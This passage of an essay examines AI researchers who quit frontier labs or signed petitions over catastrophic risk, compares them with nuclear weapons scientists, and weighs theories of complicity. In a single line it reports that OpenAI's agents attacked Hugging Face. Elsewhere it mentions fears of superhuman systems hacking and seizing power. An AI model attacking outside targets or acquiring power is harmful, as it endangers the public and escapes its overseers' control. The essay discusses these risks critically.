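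Leike left a month later, after voicing his concerns for as long as he thought it might work. He wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do alignment research, but that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time before reaching "a breaking point".

Salib treated these departures as strong evidence because the people leaving gave up a lot. In his view, OpenAI was arguably the best place to work on the problem they cared about most, so they would not have left unless the company had abandoned it. The argument fits Kokotajlo, who was prepared to lose most of his money. It fits Leike less well, because he was soon doing similar work at Anthropic, a rival lab. He evidently preferred Anthropic to OpenAI, but he may not have thought that people should stop building frontier AI.

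Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. His letter was much less specific. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He wrote that he had seen this in himself and in the company, where people faced constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". SFist (2026) reports that he warned the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he planned to study poetry.

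Fifteen days later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Nobody has shown that Sharma had this decision in mind, and he named no decision or policy. His letter is still unusual evidence because he included himself among those under pressure, while most people who resign describe their colleagues' compromises.

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week over its advertising plans, which she feared could lead to the manipulation of ChatGPT's users. People who leave the labs on principle do so for different reasons.

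### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Unlike Leike and Sharma, who had worked on making models safe, he had spent three years making them more capable, working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the whole thread.

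Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes better than OpenAI's but kept building because "they believe no one else will act responsibly", which left them "locked in a race to get there first".

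He called this a hubristic gamble that no company should launch from its private Slack. He argued that anyone trying to solve alignment at top speed should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better option. He did not think the situation was hopeless. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more likely, although preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

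In his last post, he asked other lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He had chosen to leave, but he was asking them to speak out.

The next day he told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept his OpenAI shares, which probably made it easier to give up Anthropic's. They could also have given him a motive to criticise Anthropic, since OpenAI would benefit if customers left its rival. But he was at least as hard on OpenAI in his thread, and anything that frightened investors away from AI would have cost him money.

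Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This can be reconciled with his claim that the company was not acting responsibly if he objected to what Anthropic was trying to do rather than how carefully it did it. A company can follow all its own procedures while building something that, in his opinion, nobody should be building yet. His worry about procedures was about the future, when a company under pressure to race would "have to cut corners". He added that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at the lab about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing on.

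Critics pointed to his short time at Anthropic, which he put at four months. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, some critics said six weeks, and the Daily Caller reported that he had joined in July, which would make it about two months. His statement that he left two months short of a six-month requirement fits only the four-month figure. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained of "lies" about how long he stayed, and thought it absurd to call him an entry-level employee when he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

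Four months is long enough to learn how colleagues talk, and Coxon reported that many in the industry now used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame". But it is probably too short to judge whether a company's standards have slipped, since he had no earlier years there to compare. His description of OpenAI therefore deserves more weight, though he was only one of several thousand employees.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepted Coxon's account of what people at the two companies think, and found it alarming that many of them had worked out justifications for continuing. But he did not accept Coxon as an authority on whether AI could wipe out humanity, and noted that Coxon had not yet set out an argument that it could. Marcus thinks the claim is wrong, and that years of such warnings have mainly helped the companies raise money.

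### Speaking out without leaving

The largest protest by lab staff had little to do with safety. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He was back within five days. Hirschman thought that voice works best when people can credibly threaten to leave, and this is a clear example. Many of the signatories also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares.

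Thirteen current and former staff, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024, shortly after the row over OpenAI's exit agreements. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them much, because these laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal.

They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff send concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted a culture that tolerated open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies not punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. A company could reasonably object that each employee would then decide for herself when the channels had failed. The signatories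 answered that a good anonymous channel would make public disclosure unnecessary.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names. Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, by name. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, Meta's chief AI scientist, and senior staff at Google did too. Leike signed as an Anthropic employee.

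They asked only that the American government support an international effort to create the technical and political tools the world would need "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. They did not say what should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last or who would decide, and they promised nothing about their own work. They also avoided the word "extinction" in their joint text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one (*More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, 2026).

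A bolder text would have attracted fewer signatures, and several people who signed this one had more to say. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "the world is locked in a deadly race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. But one copy of the page listed 1,171 signatories and only 76 personal comments, about one for every 15 people.

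The 1,386 people who have signed so far are still a minority. Anthropic and OpenAI together employ about 9,800 people, so even if every signatory worked at one of those two companies, 86% of their staff would not have signed. Many of the rest work in sales, law or office management, and some may never have heard about it. Others may think AI isn't very dangerous, or prefer to argue their case in meetings. Some may stay silent out of fear, and others because they are content or busy.

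### Did hidden fear come out all at once?

The economist Timur Kuran studied how opinions that seem rare can suddenly turn out to be common. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the term *preference falsification* for hiding what one wants because of what others might think. When many people do this, each sees only the others' public behaviour and concludes that hardly anyone agrees with her.

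Suppose that ten researchers are all privately frightened (the example is adapted from Kuran). The first will speak whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who will speak only after the other nine. Only the first speaks, because everyone else needs at least two others to go first. Now suppose the second becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She speaks, so the third does too, then the fourth, until all ten have spoken. Nobody's view of AI has changed, though an outsider would think that opinion had been transformed.

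Zvi Mowshowitz called the reaction to Coxon's thread a "preference cascade", and some of the evidence fits. Coxon said that senior people hid some of their fear from the press. Within hours Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, backed much of what he had said, and their colleague Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate". Schulman had said his July signature was partly meant to establish "common knowledge". The isolated researchers in Kuran's account lack this knowledge because each knows her own opinion but not that the others share it.

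But the lab leaders' 2023 statement about extinction and the staff's July 2026 statement show that the fear was not very well hidden. The day before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI publicly warned that the world was unprepared, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). If there was a cascade among the staff, it had started by July, and in September they mainly became blunter.

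Their private opinions may also have changed. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and someone who first became frightened in July had no fear to hide in May. Kuran warned that after a sudden shift people exaggerate how long they have held the winning view, so interviews conducted now would not settle whether the fears are new. Gladstone AI's 2024 interviews are better evidence, because some lab staff were already expressing serious fears in private.

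People can also hide a lack of concern. Sun suspects that an executive who cares little about safety might pretend to care in order to recruit researchers who do. An engineer at Anthropic who thinks the danger is tiny may not tell her colleagues. She has had even more reason to keep quiet since September, so the number of frightened people could now look larger than it is.

The public's reaction needs a different explanation, because most readers of the thread had no secret opinion about superintelligence to reveal. The thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo, whereas Leike's resignation thread had drawn 6.1 million and Sharma's letter about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, considers an *availability cascade* as an explanation. Kuran coined the term with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to describe people coming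 to believe a claim because they keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

Lichtenberg also notes that Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so they were readier to hear bad news about AI. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. As paddo says, this looks like an ordinary press embargo. The thread's initial spread was therefore less spontaneous than its admirers suggest, although a press plan alone could not have produced 169 million views.

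### What did leaving and speaking change?

Some of what happened next was plainly a response to what staff had done. In other cases one event merely followed another.

| What people did | What followed | How strong is the link? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff threatened to leave together, November 2023 | Altman returned within five days | Strong, since this was their demand, though investors wanted it too |
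| Kokotajlo refused to sign and Piper published the terms, May 2024 | OpenAI withdrew the terms | Strong, since OpenAI was answering her report |
| 13 people signed *Right to Warn*, June 2024 | California passed a law in 2025 that protects some lab staff who report catastrophic risks | Plausible, but the law had many other supporters |
| More than 1,100 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September | Weak, since the accord sets no limit on speed |
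| Coxon resigned, September 2026 | Amodei published his essay on pacing four days later | Unproven, since other events were pushing him the same way |

The two strong cases concern how OpenAI treated its own people. Staff could say exactly what they wanted, and a few executives or directors could grant it in a day. Nobody can slow the AI industry so easily, and no one has yet shown that a resignation or petition has done so. California's law protects reports to managers and the authorities but not public posts, and it mainly covers employees whose job is to deal with serious risks. A pretraining researcher like Coxon probably would not qualify.

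Coxon's influence is easy to overstate. Altman had talked about a need to slow down in July, and according to the Inquirer, Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed his bill against superintelligence when Coxon resigned. Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In paddo's view, this "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Amodei accepted the diagnosis but rejected the temporary ban. That was fair for the following week, but it has looked too harsh since November, when Anthropic delayed training its next model. However, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he did not attribute it to a departing employee either.

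Coxon got people who had stayed at Anthropic to say more. Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk in a direct reply to him. That reply had more than 37 million views by the time Marcus reproduced it, about six times as many as Leike's resignation thread. Hubinger kept his job and his shares, but he probably wouldn't have reached that audience if Coxon had not given up his own.

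## How did scientists who built nuclear weapons live with their work?

People who build frontier AI sometimes compare themselves with the physicists who built the atomic bomb. When Kevin Roose of the New York Times visited Anthropic in 2023, some of its staff likened themselves to Robert Oppenheimer. Geoffrey Hinton told the same newspaper that he used to justify his work by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" problems, but no longer did. There is much more evidence about how weapons scientists justified themselves than about how AI researchers do, because the physicists left letters, memoirs and sworn testimony about their reasons, and scholars later spent years among their successors.

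### When Germany gave up

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, attracted many scientists who feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, was one of them. The blog post *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005) quotes his recollection that he gradually "worked out a rationale" for the research. He reasoned that if Hitler had a bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it, so the Allies needed one too. Rotblat never imagined that they would drop theirs, even on Germany.

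By March 1944 Rotblat was at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Rotblat says he felt this was a betrayal of an ally, since thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave.

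The laboratory's intelligence chief responded with a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily show that agents had invented the conversations in it. The chief admitted that the dossier was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

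Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. Among the minority who did have scruples, the reason he heard most often for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. These scientists meant to join the debate about its use after the test. Some put the debate off until Japan had surrendered, because they believed the bomb would save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

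Rotblat was recalling conversations from forty years earlier, so his ranking of these reasons is only rough. He may also be a little hard on the people who stayed through that winter. In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of a German bomb until the last day of the European war. Rotblat apparently had better information. But nobody could give fear of a German bomb as a reason after Germany surrendered in May, and the work continued. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist who left on moral grounds once the German threat had gone.

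### The meeting in the cyclotron building

Robert Wilson, who led a group at Los Alamos and had been a pacifist before the war, stopped to ask why he and his colleagues were continuing. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, he describes putting up notices early in 1945 for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers, but then came to the meeting and dominated it.

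About 20 people discussed why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won, and they agreed to finish it. Wilson later called their argument a "rationalization". Governments were about to meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations, and the physicists thought that if those governments planned the peace without knowing that atomic bombs were possible, it would not be a true peace. They also suspected that the military would keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it first.

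This was a serious argument, but it depended on testing the bomb before governments signed the United Nations Charter. They signed it on 26 June 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July. The reason the group had settled on in the winter had lapsed, just as the German one had, and the scientists carried on working. People at the meeting had hoped for a demonstration, but the public learned of the bomb from the destruction of Hiroshima.

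Richard Feynman, whom Wilson had recruited, remembered finding Wilson miserable after the test while everyone else celebrated. "It's a terrible thing that we made," Wilson told him. In the 1981 documentary *The Day After Trinity*, Wilson said he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany was defeated, and that he knew of nobody who had left or suggested it. Rotblat had left months earlier, but he was under orders to hide his reason. After the war, Wilson refused any work that required a security clearance, according to Hiroshima & Nagasaki Remembered's *Robert Wilson (1914-2000)*.

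### Objections from inside the project

The Chicago scientists had more time to think, because they had largely finished their main task of working out how to produce plutonium. Franck and colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that countries would need to control the weapon together. If no agreement was possible, they thought America would do better to keep the bomb hidden and delay the arms race. They predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

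The scientists finished their report too late to influence the main recommendation. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) notes that on 1 June, ten days earlier, a government committee had backed using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then organised a petition to the President. In a letter sent with an early draft (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he asked colleagues to go on record "however small the chance" of changing anything. He pointed out that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, even though those Germans would have risked their lives, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

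That draft opposed any use of the bomb at that stage of the war. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was milder and asked the President not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. Seventy people signed, at least 12 of whom worked in biology or health. Perhaps studying what radiation does to bodies made the victims harder to forget. The signatories did not offer to stop work, and neither did those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* 81 years later. Neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to *Szilard Petition*.

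Szilard also asked for help from Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos. Teller (1945) replied in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, "I have no hope of clearing my conscience". He admitted that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He wrote that he would quit if Szilard convinced him that it was wrong, but that he would not protest, because happening to have built the bomb gave scientists no right to decide how to use it. He thought that using it in combat might help by convincing everyone that the next war would be fatal.

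Teller was more honest about his motives than most, but he did not keep to his principle. When a colleague wanted him to object to a weapon, he argued that scientists should be modest. Four years later he was lobbying hard for the government to build a hydrogen bomb.

### What Oppenheimer meant by "technically sweet"

In October 1949 a committee chaired by Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, which could be far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The others hoped America could set an example by holding back. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954) records him explaining that "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made".

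In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design for the hydrogen bomb. In 1954, at a hearing on whether he should lose his security clearance, Oppenheimer said his committee would have written a different report if it had known in 1949 what it learned by 1951. He said that scientists who spot a "technically sweet" idea pursue it at once, and leave any argument about its use until they have made it work. He added that he didn't think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb.

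Oppenheimer made his "technically sweet" remark, which people usually quote as a confession, while the government was questioning his loyalty, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. He therefore had good reason to make his opposition sound like a technical judgement that later discoveries had overtaken. He was also wrong to say that scientists argued about what to do with the atomic bomb only after it worked, since he had sat through Wilson's meeting before then.

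The remark is still a strange defence. If the committee objected to the weapon because it was evil, a more elegant design should not have changed its mind. Oppenheimer gave a better reason in the same testimony, when he said it had become clearer to him that America probably could not have stopped the Russians from building one. This is a version of the replaceability argument, which does depend on how easy the weapon is to make. It is hard to know which reason moved him.

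### Livermore and the settled profession

Teller helped found a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, and by the 1980s designing nuclear weapons was an ordinary career. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco until he debated a Livermore scientist at a local school and was impressed. In 1987 he moved to Livermore to study weapons scientists, the subject of his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

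MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that three-quarters of the weapons scientists an anthropologist studied were active Christians, and that a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. The scientists liked having strong funding and fairly free research without a university's low pay and constant grant proposals. They did not fear the weapons they designed.

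Recruits arrived with very different politics, but Gusterson found that they came to share the belief that the laboratory designed nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them. Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project for almost the same reason. But his reason depended on the threat of a German bomb, so he could see when it no longer applied. A Livermore scientist could go on believing in deterrence for as long as any rival had nuclear weapons, and only a nuclear war would prove him wrong.

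Secrecy also changed the recruits. They could not discuss their work at home, and investigators looked into their private lives before granting clearance. In a passage from his book, reproduced in LASG's *Working with Secrets*, Gusterson describes how this secrecy and scrutiny set them apart as an elite, made them loyal to the group and taught them to watch themselves. The same page quotes Debra Rosenthal's interviews at two other weapons laboratories. Scientists there could not list classified projects on a public résumé, and one told her, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave."

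Test explosions were the high point of a designer's work, and Gusterson saw them as a kind of initiation ritual. A young scientist spent months preparing a device and then saw it go off as predicted, which taught him that experts could control these weapons. He had less occasion to think about what they do to people. Danny Reviews' *Nuclear Rites* notes that the laboratory's culture encouraged scientists to identify with machines more than with bodies. The review also points out that secrecy prevented Gusterson from watching the scientists at work, so he relied on interviews, in which people may have made their reasoning sound neater than it was.

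### Learning to talk about nuclear war

Carol Cohn studied the strategists who planned how to use the weapons, and she changed more than she expected to. She attended a summer workshop in 1984 and then spent a year at a university centre for defence analysts. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) recounts that the analysts spoke of "clean bombs" and called dead civilians "collateral damage". She liked many of them and soon found their jargon fun to use.

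When Carol Cohn asked defense intellectuals questions in plain English, they treated her as ignorant. When she used their vocabulary, they took her seriously, but it lacked words for some of what she wanted to say. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist, and the nearest respectable term was "strategic stability", which referred to the balance of weapons. The more she talked this way, the "less frightened" she was of nuclear war. She could go for days without thinking about the people the weapons would burn.

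In one of Cohn's examples, two countries have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and it takes two warheads to destroy an enemy missile in its silo. If one country fires everything, it destroys 500 of its victim's missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 500. Cohn quotes a writer who concluded that the aggressor ends up "worse off than the aggressed". That conclusion makes sense only to someone who counts missiles and leaves out the people in the victim's country, where perhaps a thousand nuclear bombs have just exploded. For this reason, Cohn thought that blunter words alone would not help much.

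Cohn's account describes only one person, and people often become less afraid of something they discuss every day, whatever words they use. Colleen Larkin adds her own case in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025). She read Cohn's paper as a student, before she knew the jargon, and went on to become a nuclear scholar. Although she had been warned, she later caught herself feeling frustrated with newcomers who recoiled from the language. Because she had read Cohn, she was more likely to notice such a change and to explain it in Cohn's terms.

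AI researchers can be much blunter than the strategists. Evan Hubinger, for example, wrote without euphemism that AI could "kill all humans". Cohn's more useful warning for them is that experts can get so absorbed in comparing plans that they stop questioning what the plans share. She had arrived wanting to get rid of nuclear missiles, but found herself weighing better and worse ways of basing them. Someone who spends her days comparing safety plans for the next model could similarly stop asking whether to build it.

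### The biologists who stopped

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some of them argued about experiments before doing them, the reverse of the order Oppenheimer described. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria that live in the human gut. After other scientists objected, he postponed the experiment.

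In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knew, biologists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restart most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits.

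Several things made this easier than stopping work on a bomb. The field was small, and its leading researchers called for the pause themselves. They gave up particular experiments for some months and could do other research in the meantime. Public agencies paid for most of the work, so they could make the precautions a condition of their grants. Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Berg wrote in Nature in 2008 that scientists could speak freely at Asilomar because most of them worked for public institutions, and that this was no longer true.

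The pause also could not stop a state that was determined to break it, because it was a voluntary agreement among researchers. Nobody noticed this weakness at the time. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was secretly setting up a programme to make biological weapons with the same techniques.

AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017, partly in imitation of the biologists. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the resulting principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but they did not agree to postpone anything. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026 were closer to what the biologists did. Each company stopped particular kinds of training or testing until it had better containment, though each decided by itself when to resume.

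### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The American government owned the atomic bomb. Officials censored the Franck Report, and Szilard's petition did not reach the President in time. Researchers at frontier labs can publish their fears, and their chief executives can postpone a training run without asking anyone, so it is harder for them to say that the decision belongs to someone else. Teller could at least argue that the public, through its government, should decide what to do with the bomb, whereas a researcher who defers to her company is leaving the decision to people the public did not elect.

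The physicists were also working during a war that was killing thousands of people a day, and many sincerely believed that the bomb would shorten it. Some could not have resigned, including at least two signers of Szilard's petition who were soldiers in the Army's Special Engineer Detachment. Staff at AI labs can point to rivalry with China or to patients waiting for cures, but they are free to leave and would easily find other work.

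Pay is another large difference. Los Alamos paid its scientists roughly what they had earned at their universities and gave them no shares, yet nearly all of them stayed when Germany surrendered. This suggests that curiosity, momentum and loyalty to colleagues can keep people at such work without high pay. Critics who attribute AI researchers' choices mainly to money may be underestimating these other motives.

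Nuclear scientists differed most from AI researchers in their fears. Most of the physicists worried about what governments would do with the bomb, and the Livermore scientists did not fear their weapons at all. The physicists did consider one way the work itself might kill everyone. In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, but Hans Bethe and others concluded from calculations before the first test that it could not happen. AI researchers have no equivalent calculation, and some continue their work while putting the chance of human extinction at 10% or more.

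The history of nuclear weapons has few examples of people who thought their own project might end humanity and kept working on it. Edward Teller came closest in 1945, when he told Leo Szilard that the work was terrible and that he expected no forgiveness for it. He spent much of the next half-century defending nuclear weapons and showed little sign of the guilt he had described.

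## Are those who stay complicit?

Edward Teller felt guilty about his work but continued it, while the scientists at Livermore continued theirs without guilt. Whether they felt guilty doesn't determine whether they did wrong, and the same is true of AI researchers. A researcher can be complicit only if there is a wrong to share in. No AI system has caused a catastrophe yet, but exposing people to serious danger can wrong them even if no harm results. Most people would say that a drunk driver wrongs the people he endangers, even if he gets home without hitting anyone.

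### A risk nobody agreed to

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift, and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. AI companies offer much larger benefits, but they put eight billion lives at risk, and unlike the driver they haven't asked the people they endanger. Häggström thinks the risk is well into double-digit percentages. He concludes that building ever more powerful AI is "morally impermissible" without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone.

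He doesn't think every risk needs permission. People may cross a street even though doing so has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster. The limit has to lie somewhere in between. Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% risk of extinction, calls this limit the "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

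Häggström's argument is weakest on consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but Häggström admits that if each of eight billion people could veto a technology, there would be no new technology. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know the subject well. Hardly any invention has met that standard, but it seems reasonable to ask for more consent as the stakes rise, and some of the people building AI think it might kill everyone.

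The taxi example also leaves out competitors. AI companies say that if they wait until it is safe, a competitor will take the same risk with the same people, just as another driver might jump the open bridge with the same passengers on board. That might be a reason for a more careful driver to take the wheel, but he could still ask the passengers first.

### Taking part without making a difference

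Häggström judges companies and their leaders. Extending that judgement to an employee requires an account of how people come to share responsibility for what a group does.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz developed his account of complicity partly by thinking about the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that about 8,000 men flew in 1,000 planes, and the firestorm would have killed just as many people if one plane had not flown. Each airman can truthfully say that he made no difference. Kutz still holds them all accountable, because each intentionally took part in what they did together. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) quotes his principle that a participant is accountable for the joint harm "independently of the actual difference I make".

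This means that every airman, though not necessarily a murderer, owes something that a man who spent the war at home in Iowa does not, such as regret, an honest look at his own part, and perhaps some effort at repair.

Two of Kutz's other examples are closer to AI. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. He may dislike the company's aims, but he keeps working with it, so Kutz counts him as complicit. Miriam, a pacifist, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department pays for and will probably use in weapons. She says, "I only work in the lab." Kutz replies that her research makes sense only as part of the larger project.

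Pauer-Studer objects that this relies too much on psychology, since someone good at deceiving herself could keep believing that she only works in the lab. Pauer-Studer would ask whether a person's description of her job is coherent, given what the organisation does and how it runs. Suppose an alignment researcher says that her job is to make sure nothing dangerous gets out. That description is coherent if her team can hold back a model, but much less so if the team writes a report for a launch whose date managers have already fixed.

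Other critics think Kutz should not have dropped causation, because an airman whose bombs helped to light the fire was one of its causes, even if it would have burned without him. Kutz has partly moved towards their view. *Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007), on accomplices in criminal law, argues that an accomplice need not have contributed to the crime, but that his act must at least have had the potential to contribute.

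### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a theory to help aid workers who have to deal with warlords. Their summary of it, *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong and treats it as a matter of degree. People who carry out the wrong together are "co-principals", which is worse than being complicit because each bears full responsibility for the result.

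How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her own act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purposes. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* turns this into an equation:

**blame = responsibility × (badness × contribution + shared purpose)**

A person is responsible for contributing to a wrong only if she acts voluntarily and knows both that she is contributing and that the act is wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but he isn't responsible for it, so he isn't to blame. How much a person contributes depends on how essential her part is, how close it is to the harm, and whether she could undo it. Someone who dislikes the wrongdoers' aims can still deserve blame for helping them.

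Nobody can measure these quantities, but the equation implies that a researcher who believes her work may kill everyone deserves more blame than a colleague who does the same job without having thought about it, because knowledge increases responsibility. The colleague still deserves some blame, since the extracts in *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)* also count what a person could and should have known. It would now be hard to work at a frontier lab without hearing about the danger.

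### Four people at one company

Suppose that a company is wronging the public by racing to build superintelligence, and that four of its employees know it.

| Employee | Does she take part, on Kutz's account? | How much does she contribute, on Lepora and Goodin's? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who trains models | Yes | A lot; she may even be a co-principal |
| Alignment researcher | Yes | Anything from nothing to a lot, depending on how the company uses her work |
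| Policy officer | Yes | Little if he explains the risks to officials; a lot if he defeats a law that would have restrained the company |
| Cook | Probably not | Very little |

The researcher who trains the model performs the dangerous act itself, so she is more like a member of the bank-robbing gang than like the teller. Kutz would not excuse her for having doubts, just as he does not excuse the land-mine engineer. Neither the four nor their employers want anybody to die, but they may share the purpose of building superintelligence ahead of rivals despite the danger.

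Kutz disagrees with Lepora and Goodin most sharply about the alignment researcher. Kutz considers her complicit because she has joined the project, even if everything she does makes it safer. Lepora and Goodin hold that work does not contribute to the wrong if it only lowers the danger. But if the company could not sell its next model without her, she may be more essential than most of the people who train it.

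A lab may have hundreds of researchers but only a few people who talk to legislators, so one policy officer can matter more than a typical engineer. He is easy to overlook because he never works on a model.

The cook would make the same lunch for a bank, and his work makes sense without reference to AI. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would widen Kutz's principle so that knowing participation is enough, which might make the cook complicit. Free lunches do keep engineers at their desks. But if the cook is to blame under a theory, so are the electricity company and the landlord, and we then learn little about anyone from that theory. If his employer pays him partly in shares, he has more of a stake in the project's success and can less easily say that it has nothing to do with him.

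### George the chemist

In 1973 Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, whose choice resembles that of a researcher recruited by a frontier AI lab. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, George has just finished his doctorate. His health is poor and he can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George is against such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but says that the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins. If George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will push the research along faster.

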